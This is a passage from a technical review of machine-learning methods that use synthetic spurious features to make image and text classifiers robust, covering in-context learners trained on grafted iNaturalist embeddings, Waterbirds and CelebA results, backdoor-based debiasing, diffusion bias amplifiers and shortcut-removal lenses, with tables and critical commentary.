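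*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) provides a precedent for this idea. The researchers turned one dataset of handwritten digits into many tasks by multiplying the pixels by a random matrix and shuffling the class labels. With few tasks, their transformer memorized them all. With more, it learned to recognize which of the known tasks it was facing. It learned to solve new tasks from examples only when it was trained on at least 8,192 tasks. The threshold may differ in other settings, but the 191 iNaturalist categories already give more than twice that many pairs, even before grafting or shuffling.

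The transformer of Kirsch and colleagues took scrambled pixels as input, which hurt its accuracy. After training on digits and then receiving 99 labelled examples of a new task, it classified 73.7% of digits correctly but only 19.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing gives 10%. When the inputs are DINOv2 embeddings instead, much of the visual recognition is done before the transformer starts.

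Harutyunyan and colleagues measured what permutations and balanced queries each contribute by training and testing networks on the same dataset. Training these networks still required the true background labels, which were used to sample the balanced queries. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 4 and 512 examples in the context. In Waterbirds-severe, an added vector makes the background very easy to detect.

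| Training method | Waterbirds, 4 | Waterbirds, 512 | Severe, 4 | Severe, 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 87.0% | 84.8% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Naive, permuted | 70.9% | 92.6% | 10.9% | 77.5% |
| Balanced queries | 87.9% | 86.9% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Balanced queries, permuted | 68.4% | 92.0% | 61.9% | 90.2% |

More examples barely change accuracy without permutations, whereas with them accuracy starts much lower and climbs as the context grows, as it should if the network is learning from the examples. On ordinary Waterbirds, permutations alone are enough, probably because DINOv2 embeddings represent the background weakly. When the background is easy to detect, balanced queries are also necessary, and they raise the permuted network's accuracy from 77.5% to 90.2%.

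The need for both permutations and balanced queries is clearest on CelebA. With 512 examples, worst-group accuracy was 26.0% with permutations alone, 27.5% with balanced queries alone and 68.5% with both. On MultiNLI, the sentence task, permutations had a smaller effect.

The network trains on one dataset in these experiments, so it could in principle still have memorized Waterbirds in shuffled form. To check, the researchers took a network trained with permutations and tested it on randomly rotated embeddings, which were not part of its training. Its accuracy stayed the same apart from noise, so they found no sign of memorization. Memorization is less of a concern on iNaturalist, where the test categories are new.

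Diverse tasks also discourage memorization on their own. On iNaturalist, the network learned to make some use of its context even without permutations, though it did much better with them.

### Repeating context examples as queries

To learn from its context, a network must find the relevant example and retrieve the label next to it. Researchers attribute this ability in transformers largely to induction heads. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), if the input contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, these heads predict B. This takes two layers of attention. The first adds information about the preceding A to the token B. When A appears again, the second uses that information to locate B and retrieve it.

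In the bird example, A would be an image and B its label. The first layer copies information about the robin $x_1$ into the label token $\tilde{y}_1$. In the second layer, a query that resembles $x_1$ matches that label token and retrieves "class 0".

To encourage this, Harutyunyan and colleagues replace each query, with probability 0.25, with a random example from the context so far, so about 100 of the 400 queries are repeats. The right answer to a repeated query is already in the sequence, next to an identical embedding. The naive approach has no intermediate queries, so it cannot include such hints.

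The repeats slightly upset the balance of the queries. Only 10% of context examples are grafted, so the expected share of grafted queries falls from 50% to

$$0.75 \times 50\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 40\%,$$

and the spurious feature becomes right 60% of the time. This probably does little harm, since looking up the identical example answers a repeat perfectly and the grafted dimensions don't.

Repeats mainly speed up training. At the start, the loss stays flat until the network begins to learn from its context. This phase typically lasted about 10,000 steps without repeats and 3,000 with them. The gains in accuracy on iNaturalist were modest.

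Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images followed by a query image. In most of the training sequences, the context contained other images of the query's class. This was enough for in-context learning on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, but not on CIFAR-100 or two other sets of photographs. In-context learning emerged on all three photographic datasets when the context contained exact copies of the query image.

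Bratulić and colleagues explain this by noting that the network must learn both to copy information about an image into its label token and to look that information up, and each step is useless without the other. When images repeat exactly, the lookup only has to match identical vectors, so the network can learn it first and the copying later. Harutyunyan and colleagues got in-context learning without any deliberate repeats, so they did not need exact copies. Perhaps DINOv2 places images of the same species so close together that the lookup is easy anyway.

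### Group labels as input

The token $\tilde{y}_i$ can carry more than the class. In the basic version it is a fixed vector $u$ for class 1 and $-u$ for class 0. In the other version it stands for the group:

$$\tilde{y}_i = (2y_i - 1)\,u + (2s_i - 1)\,v,$$

where $v$ is a second fixed vector and $s_i$ is the value of the spurious feature. The four groups become $-u-v$, $-u+v$, $u-v$ and $u+v$. The query has no such token, so the network never receives the group of the image it has to classify.

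With group labels, the context marks which images have the spurious feature, so the network only has to find the dimensions that go with $s$ and discount them. With class labels alone, it must first infer that a spurious feature exists, and the only evidence is the 40 or so grafted images whose label agrees with most of their dimensions but not with the grafted ones.

Lin and colleagues proved that no procedure can do this without a further assumption about what makes a feature spurious. Here the synthetic tasks supply one. In every training sequence, the feature that fits the labels less reliably is the one that fails on the queries, so training rewards the classifier for treating that feature as spurious. This rule would fail on a natural task in which the spurious feature predicts the label better than the core feature, and the version with class labels alone could not detect the failure.

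When Harutyunyan and colleagues trained on Waterbirds alone, adding group labels to the context gave no clear improvement. A single dataset has one spurious feature, which the network can learn to ignore without the labels. On CelebA, group labels helped when examples were scarce. With 16 examples, worst-group accuracy was 39.2% with group labels and 27.0% without them, but by 512 examples the difference had shrunk to about one percentage point. On iNaturalist, where the spurious feature changes with every sequence, group labels helped even when permutations and repeats were already used.

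### Size and cost

The transformer has 80 million parameters in 6 layers and follows the design of GPT-J, a language model, but starts from random weights. The first three dimensions of each token record whether it is a context image, a query or a label. The program fills these in after the shuffle so that their positions stay fixed. For the iNaturalist runs, the researchers normalized the inputs because they expected embeddings from other datasets to differ in length.

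Training takes 4 million sequences, or 1.6 billion queries. Each of the 18,145 pairs of categories appears about 220 times, each time with different images, grafted dimensions and shuffles. This scale is normal for this kind of training. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite earlier work that used 32 million sequences to teach a transformer simple regression with only 20 input dimensions.

One run takes 125,000 steps of 32 sequences each, or about 12 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The repeats save 7,000 steps at the start, or about 40 minutes. The researchers tried three learning rates with five random seeds each, so each version of the recipe took about 180 hours. That is little compute for a network that is supposed to need no retraining for new tasks, but a lot compared with training a linear classifier on frozen embeddings.

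A larger network, with 12 layers and 120 million parameters, did not help, at least without further tuning. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 68.5% to 55.5% and varied by almost 12 points between runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect the cause was the settings, which they had tuned for the smaller network and a batch size three times as large.

On iNaturalist, accuracy on new images from the training categories was always between about 99.5% and 100%, too high to tell good settings from bad ones. The researchers therefore chose the learning rate by accuracy on grafted tasks from the 48 test categories. This makes the results on those categories slightly optimistic, but it required no labels for natural spurious features.

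### Where the recipe needs labels

| Stage | Class labels | Spurious-feature labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on iNaturalist | For every image | Free, from the grafting program |
| Choosing settings | For every image | Free, from the grafting program |
| Use, with class labels as input | For the context | None |
| Use, with group labels as input | For the context | For the context |

Both versions need spurious-feature labels during training, because the program uses them to balance the queries. After training, the version that takes class labels as input needs only ordinary labelled examples of the new task. The version that takes group labels also needs the value of the spurious feature for every context image, so somebody has to know what that feature is. This requires at most 400 extra labels, because the researchers did not expect the network to work well on longer contexts than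 it was trained on. At the 10 cents a judgment that Singla and Feizi paid, 400 labels would cost $40.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compare ERM and Group DRO with the version of their method they consider best, which uses group labels, permutations and repeats. The comparisons therefore test whether synthetic training can replace labels on the training set, but not whether it can work without any labels.

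Even the version that takes only class labels benefited indirectly from background labels in the tests on Waterbirds. Its contexts had the same raised minority share of 10% as the subsets for ERM, and raising the share required those labels. Someone without them would have to draw the images at random within each class. A context of 400 would then contain about 20 minority images, half as many as in the tests, so the network would have fewer exceptions from which to infer the spurious feature.

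Someone who has group labels for the new task can also take a simpler approach and balance the context. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a permuted network without intermediate queries on contexts of 128 Waterbirds images, 32 from each group. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 92.0% for the network that received balanced queries and 512 images in the usual skewed proportions. But the network then needs a balanced context for every new task, and building one requires group labels.

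## Whether the in-context classifier transfers

The network trained on grafted iNaturalist images is useful only if it resists spurious features that the grafting program did not make. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested it on grafted images of new species, on Waterbirds, and on Waterbirds-severe, where a long vector added to each embedding marks the background. It did well on the first two and failed almost completely on the third. These results are easier to interpret alongside those of a network trained on Waterbirds alone.

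### A network trained only on Waterbirds

This network trained with permuted embeddings and balanced queries, and its context held class labels but no group labels. It learned from its context to some degree. Swapping the two class labels at test time, so that every landbird carried the waterbird label, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 5 points, even though the labels had kept the same meaning throughout training. The network also handled new tasks without a planted spurious feature, telling apart pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy after 100 examples and pairs of amphibians and mammals with 98.5% accuracy after 512.

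The in-context classifier could not handle new spurious features. On Waterbirds-severe, it classified 100% of the majority images correctly and 0% of the minority images. It had trained on the same birds and task, and only the vector added as a spurious feature was new.

In another test, the researchers kept the ordinary Waterbirds embeddings but made the background the class and the bird the spurious feature. The network's overall accuracy was 54.4%, and its worst-group accuracy was 9.3%. These scores are close to the 50% and 0% that a network would get if it still sorted the images by bird, because it would be right whenever the bird and background matched and wrong whenever they didn't.

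Harutyunyan and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to ignore the backgrounds of Waterbirds specifically. To check, they had it predict the background again, this time using examples in which bird and background were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 58.5% overall and 41.3% on the worst group. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because even a linear probe trained on 512 examples predicts the background with only about 65% accuracy, 6 or 7 points more than the network.

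The result on Waterbirds-severe also doesn't quite fit. The added vector encodes the background too, and the network followed the vector on every image. The network may have learned to use whichever feature separates the examples most widely, which is the bird in ordinary DINOv2 embeddings and the vector in the altered ones. That would explain all three failures, but the researchers did not test it.

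### New species with grafted features

Each sequence used to train the network on iNaturalist had a different spurious feature, so the network could not succeed by learning to ignore just one. Its easiest test used the 48 held-out categories and the same grafting program. Each sequence is a separate task with its own groups, so there is no single worst group. The researchers instead report minority-group accuracy, which is the accuracy across all queries that belong to the rarer groups in their own context.

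With 400 examples, the version that receives group labels scored 99.06%, compared with 99.01% for Group DRO, 98.80% for a nearest-neighbour classifier and 98.43% for ERM. Each evaluation used 8,192 queries, half of them from minority groups, so the lead over Group DRO was about two images. The lead was larger with 128 examples (98.99% compared with 98.46%). The version without group labels scored 98.61% with 400 examples, slightly below the nearest-neighbour classifier.

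The main problem with this test is that the grafted features do little harm. ERM takes no precautions against them and still gets more than 98% of the minority images right, so a robust method has less than two points to gain. Different species are usually easy to tell apart, and grafting leaves most of the embedding untouched. The test shows that the network can learn to recognize new species from examples, which is an achievement for a transformer that started from random weights, but it is much weaker evidence of robustness.

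The researchers also picked the transformer's learning rate on these same 48 categories, which matters when the margins are this small. They acknowledge that using held-out data resembling the training set would be more principled. They chose from only three learning rates, so the transformer's advantage should be slight. The baselines had a larger advantage, since the researchers tuned them on test accuracy separately for every context length but tuned the transformer only once, at the full length.

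### Waterbirds

Waterbirds differs more from the training data, because no program has swapped any of its embedding dimensions. The comparison is also stricter for the in-context learner, because its learning rate came from the iNaturalist tasks, while the baselines were tuned on Waterbirds.

The table gives minority-group accuracy for the new species and worst-group accuracy for the other two tests. The Waterbirds contexts have 256 examples, the longest reported for this network.

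| Method | Group labels for the examples | New species, 400 | Waterbirds, 256 | Waterbirds-severe, 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-context learner | Yes | 99.06% | 92.23% | 2.34% |
| In-context learner | No | 98.61% | 91.08% | 0.50% |
| Nearest neighbour | No | 98.80% | 91.96% | 61.74% |
| ERM | No | 98.43% | 88.10% | 65.35% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 99.01% | 89.79% | 78.57% |

The same kind of network reached 92.46% when trained on Waterbirds itself with the true background labels. Training on grafted photographs of other species did practically as well, which is the paper's best evidence that synthetic features can replace labelled natural ones.

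Harutyunyan and colleagues compare the baselines only with the version that receives group labels, which scores 92.23%. Anyone who wants to avoid labelling a new dataset should expect the 91.08% scored by the version without group labels. That is still 1.3 points above Group DRO, which uses them, and 3 points above ERM. However, raising the minority share in the contexts also required background labels.

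The in-context learner compares less favourably with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training or group labels and scored 91.96%. With group labels, the in-context learner is 0.27 points ahead, well within the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.69 and 0.51 points). Without them, it is 0.9 points behind. From 16 examples onwards, the version with labels is never more than 0.7 points ahead, and with 64 examples it is slightly behind. With 512 examples, the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 93.40%, the highest score in the Waterbirds comparison. The iNaturalist network has no score at that length, which exceeds the 400 examples it trained on.

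The paper claims that the learned algorithm outperforms the baselines on Waterbirds. This holds clearly for ERM and Group DRO, but not for the simplest baseline.

It is also unclear how much the synthetic spurious features contributed. The paper reports results for networks trained on iNaturalist with different parts of the recipe:

| Training on iNaturalist, all with permutations | Waterbirds, 256 |
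| --- | --- |
| Naive approach | 89.68% |
| Balanced queries | 89.98% |
| Balanced queries and repeats | 91.08% |
| Balanced queries, repeats and group labels | 92.23% |

Balanced queries, which penalize a network for relying on the grafted dimensions, added 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. Repeating context examples as queries added 1.1 points.

The naive network also trained on grafted images, so the table does not isolate the effect of grafting. The researchers report no network trained on iNaturalist without grafting, which they would need to isolate it. Such a network might also score around 90% on Waterbirds, simply because it had learned to compare DINOv2 embeddings of animals. If so, the success on Waterbirds would have little to do with spurious features.

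### Failure on Waterbirds-severe

On Waterbirds-severe, the in-context learner got almost every image in the worst group wrong. A network trained on Waterbirds-severe itself reached 90.75%, so a transformer of this size can solve the task, but training on grafted features didn't prepare the in-context learner to do so.

The baselines show that the examples contained enough information. The added vector moves images with different backgrounds so far apart that the nearest neighbour of a waterbird on land will practically always be another image on land. The nearest-neighbour classifier and the in-context learner get the same context of 256 examples, with about 115 landbirds on land and 13 waterbirds on land. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore right about a waterbird on land only when the nearest neighbour is one of those 13. This happens often because waterbirds look alike, and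 the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 61.74%.

Group labels, which mark each example's background, hardly helped the in-context learner either. It scored 2.34% with them and 0.50% without them, and the difference may be due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs was 4 points. Group DRO used group labels to reach 78.57%.

The failure also depends on permuting the embedding dimensions. These are the results for the version with group labels and repeats:

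| Training on iNaturalist | Waterbirds, 256 | Waterbirds-severe, 256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without permutations | 85.35% | 61.86% |
| With permutations | 92.23% | 2.34% |

Permutations raised accuracy by 7 points on Waterbirds and lowered it by almost 60 on Waterbirds-severe. Networks trained without permutations were unreliable, with standard deviations of up to 12 points depending on the version, but no version collapsed. Harutyunyan and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that a network trained without permutations stores which DINOv2 dimensions distinguish animals, and an unfamiliar vector only partly disrupts that knowledge. A network trained with permutations has to infer what matters from the examples, where the vector agrees with the label 90% of the time.

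### How strong the feature can be

Using the version with group labels, the researchers gradually lengthened the added vector to find when the network stops generalizing well. It generalized well until the vector was about 40% as long as the average embedding. In Waterbirds-severe, the added vector is as long as the average embedding.

This is arguably better evidence of robustness than the result on ordinary Waterbirds. A linear classifier can easily detect even a much shorter vector, so at 40% the network was robust to a very conspicuous feature. The limit seems to depend on the feature's size relative to the rest of the embedding.

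A rough calculation suggests why the limit might be near 40%. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that the embeddings of different images are at right angles, so that the squared distance between two images is 2. A vector of length $r$, added for one background and subtracted for the other, increases the squared distance between images with different backgrounds by $(2r)^2$. The background vector then accounts for

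$$\frac{4r^2}{2 + 4r^2}$$

of the total. This is 24% for $r = 0.4$ and 67% for $r = 1$. For a grafted feature, the share is at most about 26% if all dimensions vary equally. On these assumptions, the network fails roughly where the feature becomes larger than any it met in training.

The close match is partly luck, because pictures of birds probably have more similar embeddings than the calculation assumes. If the squared distance were 1.4 instead of 2, the share at $r = 0.4$ would be 31%. But the result is consistent with the researchers' guess that the spurious features in Waterbirds-severe are much more severe than those in the grafted tasks. It also suggests that planting larger features during training might help. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not try this, but they list varying the margin that the spurious features provide as an idea for future work. They conclude that the learned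 algorithm is more brittle under severe shifts than conventional methods.

### How much the Waterbirds result is worth

On ordinary Waterbirds, the network faced a weak spurious feature, because DINOv2 embeddings represent the bird much more clearly than the background. However, *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined Waterbirds embeddings from three networks, including DINOv2, and reported that a linear layer can predict both the bird's class and the background well. This may be compatible with the 65% reached by the probe trained on 512 images, because a probe trained on all 4,795 training images could do considerably better. In that case the background is present in the DINOv2 embeddings but hard to extract from a few hundred examples,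 which is all the in-context learner gets.

In the same study, Darbinyan and colleagues measured how strongly each embedding dimension responds to the bird and to the background. With ResNet-50, keeping only the 100 dimensions that respond most to the bird raised a linear classifier's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. With DINOv2, the same procedure made the classifier worse, probably because the background is spread over many dimensions that also respond to the bird. Grafting, by contrast, always confines the spurious feature to a chosen subset of dimensions. In the in-context learner's favour, Waterbirds therefore did test it on a spurious feature with a different form from the grafted ones, even if that feature was weak.

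ResNet-50 embeddings of the same pictures would make a harder test. Darbinyan and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on them in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%, which rose to 82.9% when they trained it on images with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. A robust method could therefore gain about 23 points, compared with the 4 points between ERM and the in-context learner on DINOv2 embeddings. The existing network can't use ResNet-50 embeddings directly, because its input is 768 numbers per image and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048.

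Harutyunyan and colleagues did not try other embeddings because training is expensive, and they believe their main conclusions would not change. That seems doubtful for the Waterbirds result, because the network works with a moderately strong background but fails with a very strong one. Its score should therefore depend on how strongly the embeddings represent the background.

### No test on a natural correlation

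Waterbirds images are composites, so testing on them cannot show whether the network resists a correlation that nobody arranged. Testing on CelebA could, but the paper reports no CelebA score for the network trained on synthetic features. All its CelebA results come from networks trained on CelebA, with each person's recorded sex used to balance the queries. The same goes for MultiNLI, the sentence task.

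The CelebA experiments followed the same design as those on Waterbirds, so the researchers could probably have run the iNaturalist network on CelebA without any further training. It would have been an informative test, because the nearest-neighbour classifier falls well behind both ERM and Group DRO on CelebA. A network that had learned little more than to find similar images would do badly there, although it would do well on both Waterbirds and the new species. (The researchers conclude that their network does not simply implement nearest neighbour, ERM or Group DRO, and its collapse on Waterbirds-severe supports that. But it could still share the weakness of nearest neighbour on faces.)

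CelebA can also be expected to be difficult for other reasons. In every training task the network had to tell two species apart, whereas blond hair is one attribute among many in a photograph of a face. The spurious correlation is also different. Grafting makes the spurious feature misleading for 10% of each class, but in the CelebA contexts the researchers used, men made up 10% of the blond people and half of the others, so only one class was skewed.

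The failure on Waterbirds-severe also supports the researchers' concern about using only one type of synthetic feature. Varying the grafted dimensions between sequences exposed the network to many different spurious features, but they were all of the same kind.

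## Other ways to train with synthetic features or synthetic bias

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained their in-context learner on one image dataset and hoped that its robustness would transfer to others. Most other methods don't need robustness to transfer between datasets, because they use synthetic features or bias on the same dataset that contains the natural bias. They differ in how they use them, and so in how much prior knowledge of the natural feature they require.

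### Cancelling a known bias

Wu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor for Debias*, used an inserted feature to offset bias. The idea comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small pattern (a trigger) to some training images and gives them all the same label. The trained network then tends to give that label whenever the trigger appears. Wu and colleagues found that a trigger has a weaker effect when it matches the label less often. On 67 tasks from CelebA, they inserted triggers that correlated with the label as strongly as the person's sex or age did, and these produced biases of similar size.

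Suppose the task is to detect grey hair, and men make up 85% of the people with grey hair but only 40% of the others (made-up figures). The method then has five steps:

1. Measure the share of men in each class.
2. Put a red square on that share of the images in each class, chosen at random, and a blue square on the rest.
3. Train a network, the teacher, on the marked images. It learns that men and red squares both suggest grey hair.
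4. Mark the original images again, this time with a blue square for every man and a red square for every woman.
5. Train a second network, the student, on the unmarked images to give the outputs that the teacher gives on the images from step 4. This copying is called distillation.

Step 4 works because the squares in step 2 are independent of sex within each class, so the evidence from the two features adds up. In log-odds, a man with a blue square gets

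$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.40} + \ln\frac{0.15}{0.60} \approx 0.75 - 1.39 = -0.63.$$

A woman with a red square gets the same two terms in the opposite order. Everyone's prediction therefore shifts away from "grey hair" by the same amount, and sex no longer makes a difference. A real network may not weigh the evidence this exactly, but Wu and colleagues found that the bias fell most when the squares were about as predictive as the original feature.

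The method doesn't save any labelling, since step 4 needs a label for the sex of the person in every training image. Distillation removes the need for that label only at test time. Anyone with these labels could run Group DRO, which the paper leaves out of its comparison.

Wu and colleagues measured bias as the difference in accuracy between the two values of the spurious feature, averaged over the two classes. Over six CelebA tasks, the average gap fell from 20.4 points to 4.6, while the best alternative reduced it to 6.7. Accuracy averaged equally over the four groups rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.6%. On UTK Face, where the task was to tell whether a person is over 35 and race was the spurious feature, the gap fell from 11.5 points to 0.8 and accuracy fell by about one point. The method was less successful when the task was to predict grey hair and the spurious feature was age, with the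 gap falling only from 24.4 points to 12.5.

Some of these results may not describe the student. For two of the six CelebA tasks, the paper gives the same figures for the teacher with reversed squares and for the final method, so some of the reported gaps may still depend on knowing each person's sex or age at test time. A separate test does support the student. In predicting whether annotators had called a face attractive, the student was 78.3% accurate on unmarked images, compared with 75.5% for ordinary training. But its accuracy fell to 74.6% when every image had a red square, which is unexpected for a network trained without squares.

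Wu and colleagues also say that the method can't yet handle several biases at once. Each bias would need its own pair of triggers, and triggers quickly become less effective as more are added.

### Exaggerating the dataset's bias

Synthetic images can also help to find the minority groups when nobody has labelled them. JTT looks for them among a network's errors, but it needs group labels to stop that network before it memorizes the exceptions. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, avoid the problem by never showing the exceptions to the network that looks for them:

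1. Train a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, on the biased dataset. The model receives the class of each image.
2. Generate 1,000 images of each class.
3. Train a classifier, the "bias amplifier", on the generated images alone.
4. Run it on the real training images. Treat an image as a minority example if the amplifier gets it wrong and its loss is more than three standard deviations above the average.
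5. Train the final classifier with Group DRO on the resulting groups.

A second version replaces the last two steps with a weight for each real image,

$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{amp}}}{\ell_{\text{amp}} + \ell_{\text{final}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{amp}}$ is the loss of the amplifier and $\ell_{\text{final}}$ the loss of the classifier in training. If a waterbird on land has losses of 3.0 and 1.0, its weight is 0.75. A typical image with losses of 0.05 and 0.20 gets 0.20.

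A generator that copied Waterbirds faithfully would still put about 5% of the waterbirds on land. Ciranni and colleagues push it towards typical images with a standard technique called guidance. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the class $y$ and once without it, and combines the two predictions:

$$\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x, y) - w\,\epsilon(x).$$

If landbird pictures have more forest than the average picture, a positive $w$ adds still more forest. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.9% without guidance and 90.8% at $w = 1$.

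The method also requires the amplifier to rely on the background. In the generated images, bird and background nearly always go together, so the amplifier could use either to predict the class. If it learned to recognize the birds, it would classify the real exceptions correctly and fail to flag them. The method therefore depends on networks' usual tendency to learn the easier feature. The generator's low resolution, 64 by 64 pixels, probably helps, since it blurs a bird's beak more than a lake.

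Ciranni and colleagues tested both versions on Waterbirds and on three collections of photographs. BAR shows people doing things in typical places. BFFHQ consists of faces in which age goes with sex in 99.5% of the training images. ImageNet-A contains photographs that networks often misclassify. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, accuracy on the exceptions for BFFHQ, and average accuracy for the other two, which have no spurious-feature labels:

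| Dataset | ERM | Best earlier method without bias labels | With Group DRO | With weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 91.6% |
| BAR | 51.9% | 69.9% | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| BFFHQ | 60.1% | 73.6% | 74.7% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 30.3% | 36.0% | 39.8% | 37.5% |

On Waterbirds, this matches Group DRO with true labels, which scores 91.4% in the same comparison. The results on photographs matter more here because no experimenter inserted those features, although the makers of BFFHQ chose how strongly age and sex correlate. The lead over earlier methods is small except on ImageNet-A.

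The amplifier finds the exceptions less precisely than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the amplifier's errors separate typical images from exceptions with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ, and calls this very high. If this is ordinary accuracy, calling every image typical would score 95% and 99.5%. On Waterbirds, 89% means about 527 mistakes. Even if the amplifier missed all 240 exceptions, almost 290 of those mistakes would be typical images that it flagged. Group DRO evidently still works with this many mistakes, since using every error, without the filter on the loss, gave 90.3% on Waterbirds. The filter helped more on BFFHQ, where exceptions are ten times rarer, and raised accuracy on them from 71.4% to 74.7%.

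The method doesn't require spurious-feature labels or knowledge of what the spurious feature is. But group labels may have influenced some settings, since the researchers compared guidance strengths by worst-group accuracy and reported the best result, 90.8%.

The method assumes that the bias is strong. Ciranni and colleagues expect the generator to learn mainly the typical images when at least 95% of the data follow the correlation, and they did not test weaker correlations. The method also needs enough images to train a generator. Training one on the 19,200 images of BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one data-centre graphics card. On CIFAR-10, which has no known bias, the method reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for ERM.

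### Testing on inserted features first

Researchers also insert synthetic features to test a method before they use it on natural data. They know which feature they inserted and how well a network can perform without it, so they can measure how much of the lost performance the method recovers.

An early example comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network first trains on a task whose labels a program can generate. In the rotation task, the program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts by how much. This should force the network to recognize objects, but a watermark also gives the answer away. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, added a smaller network, the lens, which edits each image before the main network receives it. The main network minimizes its loss on the task,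 $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, and the lens minimizes

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - V(x_i) \rVert^2,$$

where $V(x_i)$ is the edited image. The first term rewards edits that make the task harder and the second keeps them small. The researchers assumed that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for the lens to remove. Nobody has to identify the shortcut, although somebody has to choose $\lambda$.

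They first planted shortcuts in CIFAR-10, either a small arrow in the corner or a slight shift between the colour channels. Both reveal which way is up. After training on rotations, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to recognize the ten classes:

| Training images | Without lens | With lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 81.8% | – |
| With arrow | 17.8% | 76.8% |
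| With colour shift | 19.3% | 73.5% |

The lens recovered about 92% of the accuracy lost to the arrow and 87% of that lost to the colour shift. The gains were much smaller on unaltered photographs from ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues tried four self-supervised tasks, and the lens added between 1.2 and 3.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet and Places205, a set of scene photographs. A standard adversarial attack used in place of the lens achieved part of this gain, and the lens was only 0.2 to 1.6 points better on ImageNet. For SimCLR, a stronger self-supervised method that was new at the time, the lens brought no gain on the usual ImageNet test but helped on a range of other tasks.

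The small gains could mean that the lens misses most natural shortcuts, or that natural shortcuts do less damage than planted ones. It's impossible to tell which from this experiment, because there is no version of ImageNet without shortcuts to compare with. Either way, a gain of almost 60 points on a planted feature was a very poor predictor of the gain on natural data.

Boland and colleagues used their noise and squares to test a method that relies on a small set of clean images. They train a "specialist teacher" on images without the spurious feature and then freeze it. The student trains on the large, corrupted dataset. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers of both networks predict the class, and the student pays a penalty when its predictions differ from the teacher's:

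$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \sum_i \alpha_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_i^S \,\|\, q_i^T\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $p_i^S$ and $q_i^T$ are the predictions of the student and teacher at layer $i$, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much they differ, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. Matching the intermediate layers is essential. On chest X-rays with noise, a student trained to match only the teacher's final output had a detection gap of 0.831 between X-rays that fit the correlation and X-rays that break it. When the student also matched five intermediate layers, the gap was 0.377.

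The researchers tested on clean images, on X-rays from another institution, and on a second collection of skin photographs. The table gives the AUC when the inserted feature followed the label perfectly in training. The last column gives the AUC of a network trained without the feature.

| Images | Inserted feature | Test images | ERM | With teacher | No inserted feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
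| Chest | Noise | Clean | 0.491 | 0.741 | 0.754 |
| Chest | Noise | Outside | 0.461 | 0.733 | 0.737 |
| Chest | Fixed square | Clean | 0.599 | 0.749 | 0.754 |
| Chest | Fixed square | Outside | 0.548 | 0.759 | 0.737 |
| Skin | Noise | Clean | 0.498 | 0.767 | 0.811 |
| Skin | Noise | Outside | 0.645 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
| Skin | Fixed square | Clean | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.811 |
| Skin | Fixed square | Outside | 0.557 | 0.697 | 0.677 |

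The student performs nearly as well as a network trained without the inserted feature and sometimes does better on outside images, although the outside skin set has only 138 images. But the comparison doesn't include the teacher's scores. The teacher trained on 20% of the original images, so some or even most of the student's accuracy may come from those clean images rather than the corrupted ones.

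The comparison with Group DRO isn't very informative either. With noise that followed the label 95% of the time, Group DRO had a gap of 0.986 on chest X-rays, worse than ERM's 0.939, even though it received the true groups. Boland and colleagues used recommended settings without tuning them to the data, and Group DRO is known to be sensitive to its settings.

The student's large dataset needs no spurious-feature labels, but someone has to pick clean images for the teacher. A few may be enough, since a teacher trained on 56 skin images still reduced the bias substantially. How clean the images must be depends on the feature. Noise or a fixed square on 5% of the teacher's images of collapsed lungs noticeably harmed the student, whereas a square in a random place did little harm even at 15%.

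Clean images were easy to get in these tests because the researchers left some images uncorrupted. With a natural feature, clean images would be the hardest to find. For example, a teacher needs X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain to learn to ignore drains, and those X-rays are the minority group.

"Clean" also refers only to the inserted feature. Boland and colleagues give chest drains as an example of a shortcut in popular X-ray datasets, but they describe no step that removes X-rays with drains from the teacher's data. A teacher could learn to rely on drains and pass this on to the student. If drains and collapsed lungs are linked in the outside X-rays too, the good scores on them wouldn't reveal this reliance. Boland and colleagues name real medical shortcuts as the critical next step.

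### When synthetic images become a shortcut

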